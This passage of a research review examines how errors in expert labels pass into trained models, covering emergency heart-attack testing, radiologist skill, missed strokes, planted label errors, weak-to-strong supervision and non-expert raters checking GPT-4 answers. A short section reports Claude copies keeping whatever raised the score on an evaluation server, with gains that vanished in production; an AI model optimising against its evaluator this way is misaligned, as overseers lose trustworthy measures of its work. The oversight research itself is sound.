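### What happened to the untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted adverse events in the 30 days after each visit instead of filling in missing test results. These events included deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of a heart attack that a blood test confirmed. Widely used rules for emergency doctors recommend considering tests for any group in which more than 2% of patients have such an event.

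The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. The 15.6% figure is imprecise because that group probably contained fewer than 100 visits. The four highest-risk groups, which together made up 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates above 2%.

Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for an invasive procedure would normally still order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet 27% of untested patients in the highest-risk group had no ECG, and 4.3% of those had an adverse event. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe this rate as significantly above 2%, but their appendix gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so this result alone does not rule out a true rate of 2%. The evidence is stronger for high-risk patients who did not get a troponin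 test, 6.6% of whom had an adverse event.

The doctors' mistakes followed a pattern. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient whose main complaint was chest pain. They also seemed to consider too few factors. The simple statistical model that best matched their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The doctors were therefore more likely to miss atypical heart attacks, much as doctors probably miss autism in girls.

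### Shifts that test more

A high rate of adverse events shows that the patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived during different shifts. Triage nurses can influence whether a doctor orders a test, and testing rates varied between shifts. Patients who arrive at the same hour on the same day of the week are assigned to shifts almost at random. Their predicted risk was almost the same on shifts with high and low testing rates.

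Patients in general did no better on shifts with more testing, but high-risk patients did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that more testing reduced deaths among high-risk patients over the following year by 34.7%, and their heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms by 41.9%. A more detailed simulation in the same paper moves high-risk patients to the quarter of shifts with the most testing. It gives a slightly smaller reduction in deaths of about 32%, or 2.5 percentage points from a rate of 7.7%.

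The claim that testing helped these patients is more believable than the size of the estimated benefit. In the simulation, a high-risk patient's chance of getting a test was 5.8% in the quarter of shifts that tested least and 32.3% in the quarter that tested most. Even if every patient had moved from the lowest-testing quarter to the highest, 2.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients would mean one death prevented for every 11 extra tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume, from clinical trials, that treatment prevents about a quarter of deaths. At that rate, even if all the extra patients tested had needed treatment, more than a third of them would have had to be on course to die within a year.

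The estimate may be too high by chance, or patients who arrive during shifts with more testing may also get better heart care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care would have helped low-risk patients too. This addresses the possibility that care was better for everyone, but not that it was better only for people with heart trouble.

They estimate that for every 100 patients doctors tested, another 61 should have been tested but weren't. Dropping the low-value tests and testing these patients would leave the total number of tests almost unchanged and cut the cost per life-year saved from $89,714 to $59,390.

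They found both kinds of mistake again in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people. Of the tests performed, 53% were of low value, and the number of undertested patients was at least 18% of the number tested. The 18% is a deliberately cautious estimate, and the insurance claims contained no ECGs or blood results. We can therefore be more confident that doctors test some of the wrong people than about how many high-risk patients they overlook.

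### Telling skill from caution

Two doctors who see similar patients may make different decisions because one is more cautious or because one is better at recognising the disease. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated these explanations using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so radiologists at the same hospital get similar patients.

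Suppose three radiologists each read the X-rays of 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| Equally skilled but more cautious | 140 | 92 | 48 | 8 |
| Less skilled | 140 | 75 | 65 | 25 |

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. They counted a miss when a patient went home without the diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed it less often, so they could not all have been equally skilled.

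A patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. Even among radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia equally often, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points.

Chan and colleagues measured how much skill matters using a model in which each radiologist gets an imperfect impression of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when that impression passes a chosen threshold. They estimated that radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A less skilled radiologist therefore has reason to diagnose more often, and a rule that made everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages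 depend on the model being right, but the finding that skill differs rests only on the near-random assignment and the return visits.

Currie and MacLeod (2016), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, similarly distinguished doctors' decision-making from their surgical skill in caesarean sections. They found that better decisions would mean fewer operations on low-risk mothers and more on high-risk ones, while better surgical skill leads to more operations on both groups.

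The radiologist study also gives reason for caution about comparing shifts. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often were less skilled. Simply comparing their patients with those of radiologists who diagnosed it less often would have wrongly suggested that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes people more likely to come back with it. Shifts that test more for heart attacks might also differ in skill, which could make testing look more or less useful than it is. Those shifts did test more patients at every level of risk, as one would expect if they were mainly readier to test, but this doesn't rule out a difference in skill.

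Like any comparison of raters, this one can't reveal a mistake that all the radiologists make. The return visits could reveal one, but only if the doctors at the second visit recognised the disease. Randomly assigning raters to AI answers, which a later section discusses, has a similar limit: it makes the raters comparable but can't show which of them is right without an independent measure of the answers.

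### Looking back from a stroke

Researchers can also start with patients who turned out to have the disease and look for earlier visits at which doctors missed it. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) searched the 30 days before 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states for emergency visits that had ended with the patient going home. In 23,809 cases (12.7%), the patient had gone home with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke.

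Some of those visits must have been coincidences, such as a sprained ankle shortly before a stroke. The researchers therefore counted only the 2,243 visits for apparently harmless headache or dizziness (1.2% of stroke admissions) as probable misses. For comparison, they looked at visits for back pain and abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause. Those visits were spread evenly over the 30 days before the stroke admission, as expected if they were coincidences, while the headache and dizziness visits clustered in the last few days.

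Visits with various other diagnoses clustered in the same way, so the 1.2% leaves out some real misses. Nationally, the two percentages correspond to between 15,000 and 165,000 missed strokes and brief warning strokes a year. This range is too wide to tell how many labels are wrong, but the timing of the visits is good evidence that many are.

Probable misses were also much more common in younger patients, making up 4.0% of stroke admissions among people aged 18 to 44 but only 0.6% among those aged 75 or over. Doctors are right to suspect stroke less readily in young people, but a model trained on records from these visits would underestimate their risk.

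Newman-Toker and Ava Liberman later developed this approach into a general method called SPADE, or Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error. It pairs a symptom such as dizziness with a disease such as stroke and checks whether the disease follows the symptom more often than chance would explain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Method to Measure Diagnostic Errors from Big Data Could be Key* presents SPADE as a way for hospitals to measure and monitor their own errors. The method uses existing hospital records and doesn't rely on another doctor, who might share the blind spot, to review the old notes.

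*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* points out that SPADE measures errors on average and is hard to apply to individual patients. A developer could learn that the labels of dizzy patients are unreliable but not which ones to change. Hospitals also use electronic triggers, which *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes as programs that search records for warning signs such as unexpected return visits. These triggers pick out individual patients, but they also flag many charts that contain no error. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* therefore proposes using SPADE's pairs to discard cases in which the later disease could not plausibly have caused the earlier symptom.

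All these searches can find a missed diagnosis only if the patient comes back to hospital. Newman-Toker and colleagues could not count people who died of a stroke after going home, or whose stroke came more than 30 days later. They also missed everyone who recovered without returning, because nothing in those patients' records contradicts the first diagnosis.

### The case for trusting experts who agree

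Recorded outcomes can be worse labels than expert decisions. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county gives them a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. A removal is serious and easy to record, but the workers are trying to judge whether the child is at risk. Many children at risk need help but not removal, and a model trained only on removals gives them low priority.

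De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using both sources of labels. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions. Where the model predicts a decision with at least 95% certainty, they treat the workers as consistent.

label = the experts' decision where they are consistent, and the recorded outcome elsewhere

Only one worker handles each call, and different shifts get different calls, so a predictable decision might reflect one person's habits. The researchers therefore estimate, for each worker, how the prediction would change if that worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They accept the experts' decision only if no small group of workers drives the prediction.

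They tried this on 46,544 calls and checked the results against two records that the models had not seen: whether a social worker who visited the home had confirmed the report, and whether the family had been offered services. The model trained on combined labels was better at picking out both kinds of case than a model trained on removals alone, and it predicted removals about as well. But these records exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate, so they can't reveal children whom the workers consistently overlooked.

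Selective testing is another argument for using expert agreement. Researchers sometimes correct for selective testing by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. They can't do this if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, and the doctors' shared judgment may then be the only information available. That judgment is often right. For example, no emergency doctor orders a heart catheterisation for an ordinary sprained ankle, and a model can reasonably learn that from them.

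### Where agreement and outcomes conflict

A blind spot also produces consistent decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent experts are correct, and that records of the decisions can't test this. To simulate what happens when this assumption fails, they took the vital signs of real emergency patients, made up a rule for who needed priority care, and invented 20 experts with various faults. The table shows how often a model ranked a random patient who needed priority care above one who didn't.

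| Simulated experts | Trained on recorded outcomes | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guess on some cases, very accurate on the rest | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Half of them turn away all women | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| All of them turn away all women | 79.5% | 60.2% |

The method can handle bias that is common but not universal, because the experts' decisions are then too unpredictable to replace the recorded outcomes. For example, doctors catch about half of strokes in dizzy patients, so the method would probably not adopt their errors. It is least safe when every expert makes the same error, for example because they all apply the same faulty definition.

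De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the worst simulation, the gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other bias simulations. A large change is a useful warning, but it could also mean that the experts have corrected a fault in the recorded outcomes. The developer also has to know which group to look at, and a blind spot may affect patients nobody has thought of as a group.

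The heart attack study and the hotline study disagree less than they seem to. Doctors tested 38% of the highest-risk patients, so on average their decisions about that group were far from consistent, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' method would mostly not rely on them. The two approaches do conflict over patients whom doctors almost never test. De-Arteaga and colleagues would use the doctors' shared decision as the label, while Mullainathan and Obermeyer would want to check it, although their comparison of shifts can't help when doctors on every shift leave such patients untested.

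Adverse events can still help reveal blind spots that doctors share. Suppose doctors almost never test a certain kind of patient. If 0.5% of these patients have a heart attack or die within a month, the doctors are probably right, but if 8% do, the doctors are probably all missing something. This check works because everyone agrees that doctors should prevent heart attacks and deaths. The hotline has no outcome that is as widely accepted. When call workers consistently investigate families whose children are never removed, the workers may share a prejudice, or removal may be a poor measure of risk, and the records fit both explanations. Expert agreement is therefore a safer label when a widely accepted outcome could have contradicted it but did not.

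### When outcomes mislead

Even a widely accepted outcome can be incomplete. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see non-fatal events only if patients came back to the same health system, and another large hospital is two blocks away. They also counted only 30 days, but heart failure caused by an untreated heart attack can take years to develop. Because both limits leave out some harm, doctors may have missed more heart attacks than the figures show.

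Acting on a decision can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often can't tell whether the patient had pneumonia, so Chan and colleagues could observe misses but not false alarms. Similarly, a social worker's visit may make a child safer, which then makes the report that prompted the visit look unnecessary.

Outcomes are most misleading when an expert's mistake causes them. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of doctors who think a patient is unlikely to recover and withdraw treatment. The patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. If doctors everywhere share that belief about one kind of patient, few such patients will get the treatment that could disprove it, and a model trained on the deaths will make the same prediction.

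## Experiments that plant a known error in the labels

Researchers who have neither an independent measurement nor a later outcome can still study inherited errors by introducing errors themselves. They deliberately change some of the labels, train a model on the altered set, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. A dispute about chest X-rays shows why ordinary data are not enough.

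### The chest X-ray dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The label "no finding" meant that the radiologist's report mentioned no disease. The researchers counted an underdiagnosis when a model predicted "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease. In the collection with the most information about patients, the models underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid (American public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other patients.

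The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence against simple noise, which would have increased both kinds of error. They conceded that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain the bias they were measuring in the models.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this concession undermines the finding. The original researchers had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose two groups each contain 100 ill patients, and radiologists recorded the disease in all of the first group but only 75 of the second. Judged by these labels, a model that repeats the pattern makes no errors and looks fair, while a model that finds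 all 200 ill patients appears to raise 25 false alarms in the second group and looks biased.

The finding therefore holds only if the test labels are correct for every group. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would also be correct, and the models would have had no biased labels to learn from.

The example with 25 false alarms can't explain the actual results, because the underdiagnosed groups had fewer false alarms, not more. Another of Bernhardt and colleagues' explanations fits better. Depending on race, 7 to 9% of the women over 40 in one collection had the label "no finding", compared with 14 to 21% of those under 40. A model that uses the same cut-off for everyone will tend to predict "no finding" more readily for the younger women. That produces more underdiagnosis and fewer false alarms even when every label is right.

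The cause matters because the remedies differ. A developer can deal with different rates of disease by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-off, but wrong labels need to be replaced. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that nobody could tell from these data whether the models were fair, and called for simulation experiments, among other things.

### Mislabeling a quarter of one group

Jones and Glocker (2025) report an experiment of this kind in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They used eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a way of splitting its patients into two groups, such as men and women. In the training data, they relabeled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on original labels.

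They also measured what they call subgroup separability, or how well a model could distinguish the two groups from the image alone. The table shows how often a model trained to do this ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

| Images | Groups | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | Men and women | 64% |
| Skin photographs | Men and women | 72% |
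| Skin photographs | Under 60, and 60 or over | 80% |
| Photographs of the retina | Under 60, and 60 or over | 81% |
| Skin photographs | Lighter and darker skin | 89% |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | Under 60, and 60 or over | 92% and 93% |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | White and non-white | 94% and 95% |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | Men and women | 98% and 99% |

When the ranking accuracy was below 90%, the planted error caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 90%, accuracy fell in the mislabeled group, and fell further as the groups became easier to tell apart. The other group was mostly unaffected.

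The reason is that a model learns a weighted average of the labels in the two groups:

chance of the label "ill" = (chance in group 1 × chance that the image is from group 1) + (chance in group 2 × chance that the image is from group 2)

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 60% of the patients with a given ambiguous image are really ill in each group. After the relabeling, 60% of these patients in group 1 are labeled "ill", but only 45% in group 2. A model that can't distinguish the groups learns the average, 52.5%, and still classifies all these patients as ill. A model that can distinguish them learns 45% for group 2 and classifies those patients as healthy.

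This protection works only if the correctly labeled group is large enough. If group 2 made up 80% of the patients, the average would be 48%, and the model would miss such patients in both groups.

The planted error was also mild. Only a quarter of the ill patients were relabeled, so most of the clear cases kept the right label, and even a model that recognises the group should go wrong only on ambiguous images. Doctors did worse in some of the medical cases described earlier, such as the chart review in which they missed more than half of the blocked arteries. When errors are that common in a recognisable group, a model that follows the majority of labels will miss even the most obvious cases.

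The 90% level comes from one size of error in one set of collections, and small losses below it may have gone undetected, so it is not a general safety limit. The original chest X-ray labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, the same kind of labels that Bernhardt and colleagues had criticised. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an error to labels that may already have contained others.

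One remedy is to stop the model from using information about the group. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information the model would have used lowers its accuracy. A developer who tests on the same flawed records will therefore measure a loss of accuracy even when the repair succeeds.

Mixing groups together probably does little to keep a language model from learning the raters' errors. A question's wording usually shows whether it is about dizziness or a sprained ankle, so the model can learn the errors on one without changing its answers on the other.

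### Machine-drawn outlines of breast tumours

Researchers can sometimes use existing errors instead of inventing them. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used 1,506 breast MRI scans on which both radiologists and a computer program had outlined the tumour. The program's outlines were worse for younger women. Parikh and colleagues treated the radiologists' outlines as the truth, so they knew where the program was wrong.

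They trained models on equal numbers of women from each age group and scored each model by the overlap between two outlines, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Trained on outlines by | Scored against outlines by | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Radiologists | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Radiologists | The program | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
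| The program | Radiologists | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Scoring the same model against the program's outlines made the age gap look 40% larger than it was. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Biased test labels hid a model's unfairness in the example based on Bernhardt and colleagues' argument, but here they exaggerated it. A developer therefore can't assume which way biased labels will distort the result.

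The true gap was 66% wider after training on the program's outlines than after training on the radiologists' outlines. Parikh and colleagues correctly describe this as amplification, but it is less clear whether the model amplified the program's own bias. Younger women got a good outline about 70% as often as older women from the program and 79% as often from the model trained on its outlines, so the model did better by this ratio. By the absolute difference between the two rates, it did worse, with a gap of 11.5 percentage points compared with the program's 8.9.

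The size of the increase is also uncertain. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the older women's outlines with the program's, using only cases where the program had done well. The gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057, an increase about two-thirds as large as in the main experiment, yet the paper describes this as no meaningful effect. Its significance tests compare age groups within each experiment, not the size of the gap between experiments. The results are good evidence that models learn this kind of bias, but they only weakly support the estimate that models make it 66% worse.

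### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

In the X-ray and MRI experiments, there was no particular reason to expect the model to be more accurate than its labels. With a large language model there might be, because it has already learned a great deal from text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people.

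They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labeled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. The measure of success is

share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

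If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Reward models had the worst results, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

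The reward model result matters most for preference labels, but the experiment's "correct" labels were the choices of the human raters whose data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A student that recovered the whole gap would have matched a model trained on those choices and inherited the raters' blind spots.

Burns and colleagues also checked whether students copied their supervisors' specific mistakes. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 10 of its 30 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

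Longer training could make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward model task often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

On the language tasks, the researchers considerably reduced the copying by also training the student to be more confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method can only help where the student's own answer is better than the label. If the student shares its supervisor's misconception, more confidence would strengthen the mistake.

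### Which errors students copy

Researchers have since tried to predict which mistakes a student will pick up. According to Li and Cai's formula, covered earlier, a student inherits the part of the error that it can represent. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare what the student and its supervisor can represent. In their theory, the student falls short of its best possible performance on the part of the task that it could have learned but its supervisor could not.

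Suppose a supervisor ignores the word "not" and labels "not good" as praise. A student that recognises negation can learn this mistake from the labels. A scattered mistake that matches none of the patterns the student mainly relies on does little harm to its answers on new examples, even if the student memorises it. Xue and colleagues measure the overlap between the supervisor's mistakes and those patterns without needing correct labels for the task. Their measure predicted the trends in student performance in experiments with 150 small models and 52 language models.

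In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of supervisor and student models on 15 language tasks. Before each student's training, they measured how similar its answers were to its supervisor's, beyond what the models' accuracy would explain. Students improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so that gap explained much of the apparent effect of similarity.

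Training raised the average student's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above its supervisor's 79.2%. The ceiling model, trained on correct labels, reached 86.3%, and Goel and colleagues used it to find out where the student's improvement came from.

| Test questions | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, ceiling model right | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, ceiling model wrong | 42.2% |

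In the first row, the student corrected its supervisor using knowledge it already had. It still got 28% of these questions wrong, although the same model could answer them after training on correct labels. In the second row, students also learned things from their supervisors that correct labels had not brought out. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge.

Neither row includes blind spots that the supervisor and student share, because both models get those questions wrong and neither can correct the other. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to choose supervisors that make different mistakes from the student, though the results are correlations and the researchers did not vary similarity on its own.

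### Supervisors with a systematic error by design

Small models make many kinds of mistakes, and only some resemble blind spots. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, gave their supervisors a specific blind spot. In one of their four image collections, waterbirds appear against water and land birds against land in all but 5% of the training pictures. A supervisor trained on these pictures tends to judge the bird by its background, so it makes regular mistakes on a recognisable kind of picture.

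The student then learned from new pictures labeled by this supervisor. When the new pictures had the same small share of unusual cases as the supervisor's training data, students did better than their supervisors in all four collections. As the researchers raised that share towards 50%, the students' advantage shrank. But when the supervisor had learned from a balanced set of pictures, the students' advantage grew with the share of unusual cases.

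Their theory gives the same result for a simplified model. With enough labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the share of unusual cases is the same in both datasets. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many labels the student gets.

A likely reason is that the extra pictures of waterbirds on land were all labeled by a supervisor that is bad at classifying them. Similarly, if someone who suspects a blind spot collects more of the neglected cases but has the same experts label them, the new data may reinforce the model's mistake.

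Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing which pictures are unusual. They retrained the student only on the examples where it was most confident, with a training rule that penalises confident disagreement with a label less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-affected kind of picture rose by an average of 21% in the bird collection and by 4% and 8% in two others.

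With the biased supervisors, the remedy worked partly by discarding unusual pictures. This protects the student from wrong labels but doesn't supply correct ones, so the student has to rely on what it learned earlier. The experiments trained only the last layer of image models, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to language models.

### Filtering and refining the labels

Developers often discard labels that the supervisor seems unsure about. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor answer each maths question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. With one pair of models on school maths problems, this raised the share of the gap recovered from 7% to 99%. The gap was about 5.6 percentage points, so the student's accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%.

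Strict filtering removed difficult questions. On a harder set of problems, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3% of the data. Beyond a certain point, filtering more strictly made the student worse. Shi and colleagues therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions and added the answers it gave consistently to the training data. This improved the student a little further.

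In maths, consistent answers were more often correct, but a supervisor with a blind spot is consistently wrong, so the filter would keep its wrong labels. A method based on expert agreement failed earlier for the same reason, when every simulated expert turned away all women. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes judging labels by a model's internal activations instead of its outputs, and warns that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student model's training when the student faces unfamiliar data.

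Another approach, label refinement, shows the stronger model some of the weak labels and asks it to write better ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that this approach has a limit when both models are biased. In their setup, a model can answer in several ways, such as by following current or outdated medical guidelines. They assume that the stronger model chooses between these ways in the wrong proportions and that the weak supervisor carries out each one imperfectly.

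The stronger model has to work out from the weak labels how the developer wants questions answered. Suppose the developer always wants answers that follow the current guidelines, but the flawed labels lead the model to infer the outdated ones 10% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels follow the outdated guidelines, and relabeling more questions doesn't change that proportion. Training directly on the weak labels, even when they are combined with the stronger model's original data, also leaves an error that more data can't remove.

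Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that reaches the right answer in their theoretical model by mathematically separating the different ways of answering, but they call it idealised and possibly impractical. Refined labels can be better than the weak ones. Under the assumptions of their proof, however, refinement can't remove a bias that affects both the labels and the model doing the refining.

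AI systems have recently become much better at finding methods that score well in these experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Copies of Claude worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Anthropic used a set of chat preferences, the kind of data on which Burns and colleagues' student models had done worst.

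According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the copies of Claude had access to an evaluation server, so they could keep whatever raised the score. Computing that score requires correct labels, which a developer with a real blind spot doesn't have. The Decoder also reports that the gains vanished in production. The copies recovered 97% of the gap when they could check their results, but that doesn't show that the method would work on errors nobody has found.

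### From planted errors to historical ones

A planted error changes only the label, but a doctor's mistake also affects the rest of the record. When a doctor misses a stroke, the record also lacks a scan, a referral and any treatment for stroke. A model given these parts of the record can use them to reproduce the doctor's decision more closely than it could reproduce a label that a researcher switched at random. In this respect, experiments with planted errors probably underestimate how easily a model learns historical errors.

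Historical errors are also more likely in some cases than others, depending on the disease. In the study of lung failure described earlier, doctors missed mild cases more often than severe ones. Jones and Glocker's random 25% was spread evenly over mild and severe disease. If the same overall share of labels were wrong but the errors were concentrated in mild cases, most mild cases could be mislabeled.

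Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiments are easier than the problem they represent. First, a large model may find human mistakes much easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because it was trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Second, that writing included many correct answers to the kinds of question in the tests, so the large model often needs only a hint to produce them.

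How much the second difference matters depends on whether anyone has already noticed the blind spot. Critics of the usual ECG criterion have published evidence that it misses blocked arteries, so a language model could have learned this and might not copy the errors in labels based on the criterion. If every expert still makes a mistake, the textbooks and articles in the model's training data probably contain it too. The model then has little correct knowledge to counter the labels, unless it can infer the truth from other facts.

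Planted errors are useful for testing a detection method because the researcher knows what the method should find. A method that misses a large planted error is unlikely to find a subtler historical one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the researcher may have chosen an error that the method handles well. A fairer test would have one team plant the error and another look for it without knowing what it is.

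## Experiments with people who rate AI answers

A developer worried about mistakes in preference labels might ask the people who provide the labels to check the answers more carefully. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well checking works when the checkers are not experts.

### Checking answers without expert knowledge

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and experts had verified which was right. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate.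 Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI help, and gave a third estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer unread. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Participants with the list did no better than those without it (73% compared with 74%).

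On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, research made participants *more* confident in the wrong answer. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research gave them some useful information, but not enough to move them away from the wrong answers.

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI's answer, found nothing and took that as support. Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned up a contradiction if the answer was wrong. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

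Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. The experiment alone can't establish this, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. People who hadn't seen it might have found the same misleading web pages.

Participants also tended to struggle with the same questions. Their confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much from question to question as from person to person. Some of this variation arose simply because some questions were harder than others, but the pattern means that a larger panel of similar people would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

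Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who didn't (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). Those who sent none did best. If questioning the model exposed its mistakes, one would expect people who sent more messages to do better, but they may also have sent more messages about harder questions.

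A simpler strategy could explain much of the benefit. People could answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70. The model also scores 70, and is as accurate on the questions the person knows as on the others. Together they score 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82, though the person has never examined the model's reasoning. If a better model already gets those 40 questions right, the person adds nothing, and all the model's mistakes on the other 60 get through.

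In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions after talking freely with an older model. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Showing people a written argument for each answer raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. The participants were lay people, the help was simple, and the questions were chosen to be hard for them. Accuracy might be higher with expert raters, or with a full debate between two AI systems, which a later section discusses.

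### Swapped preferences

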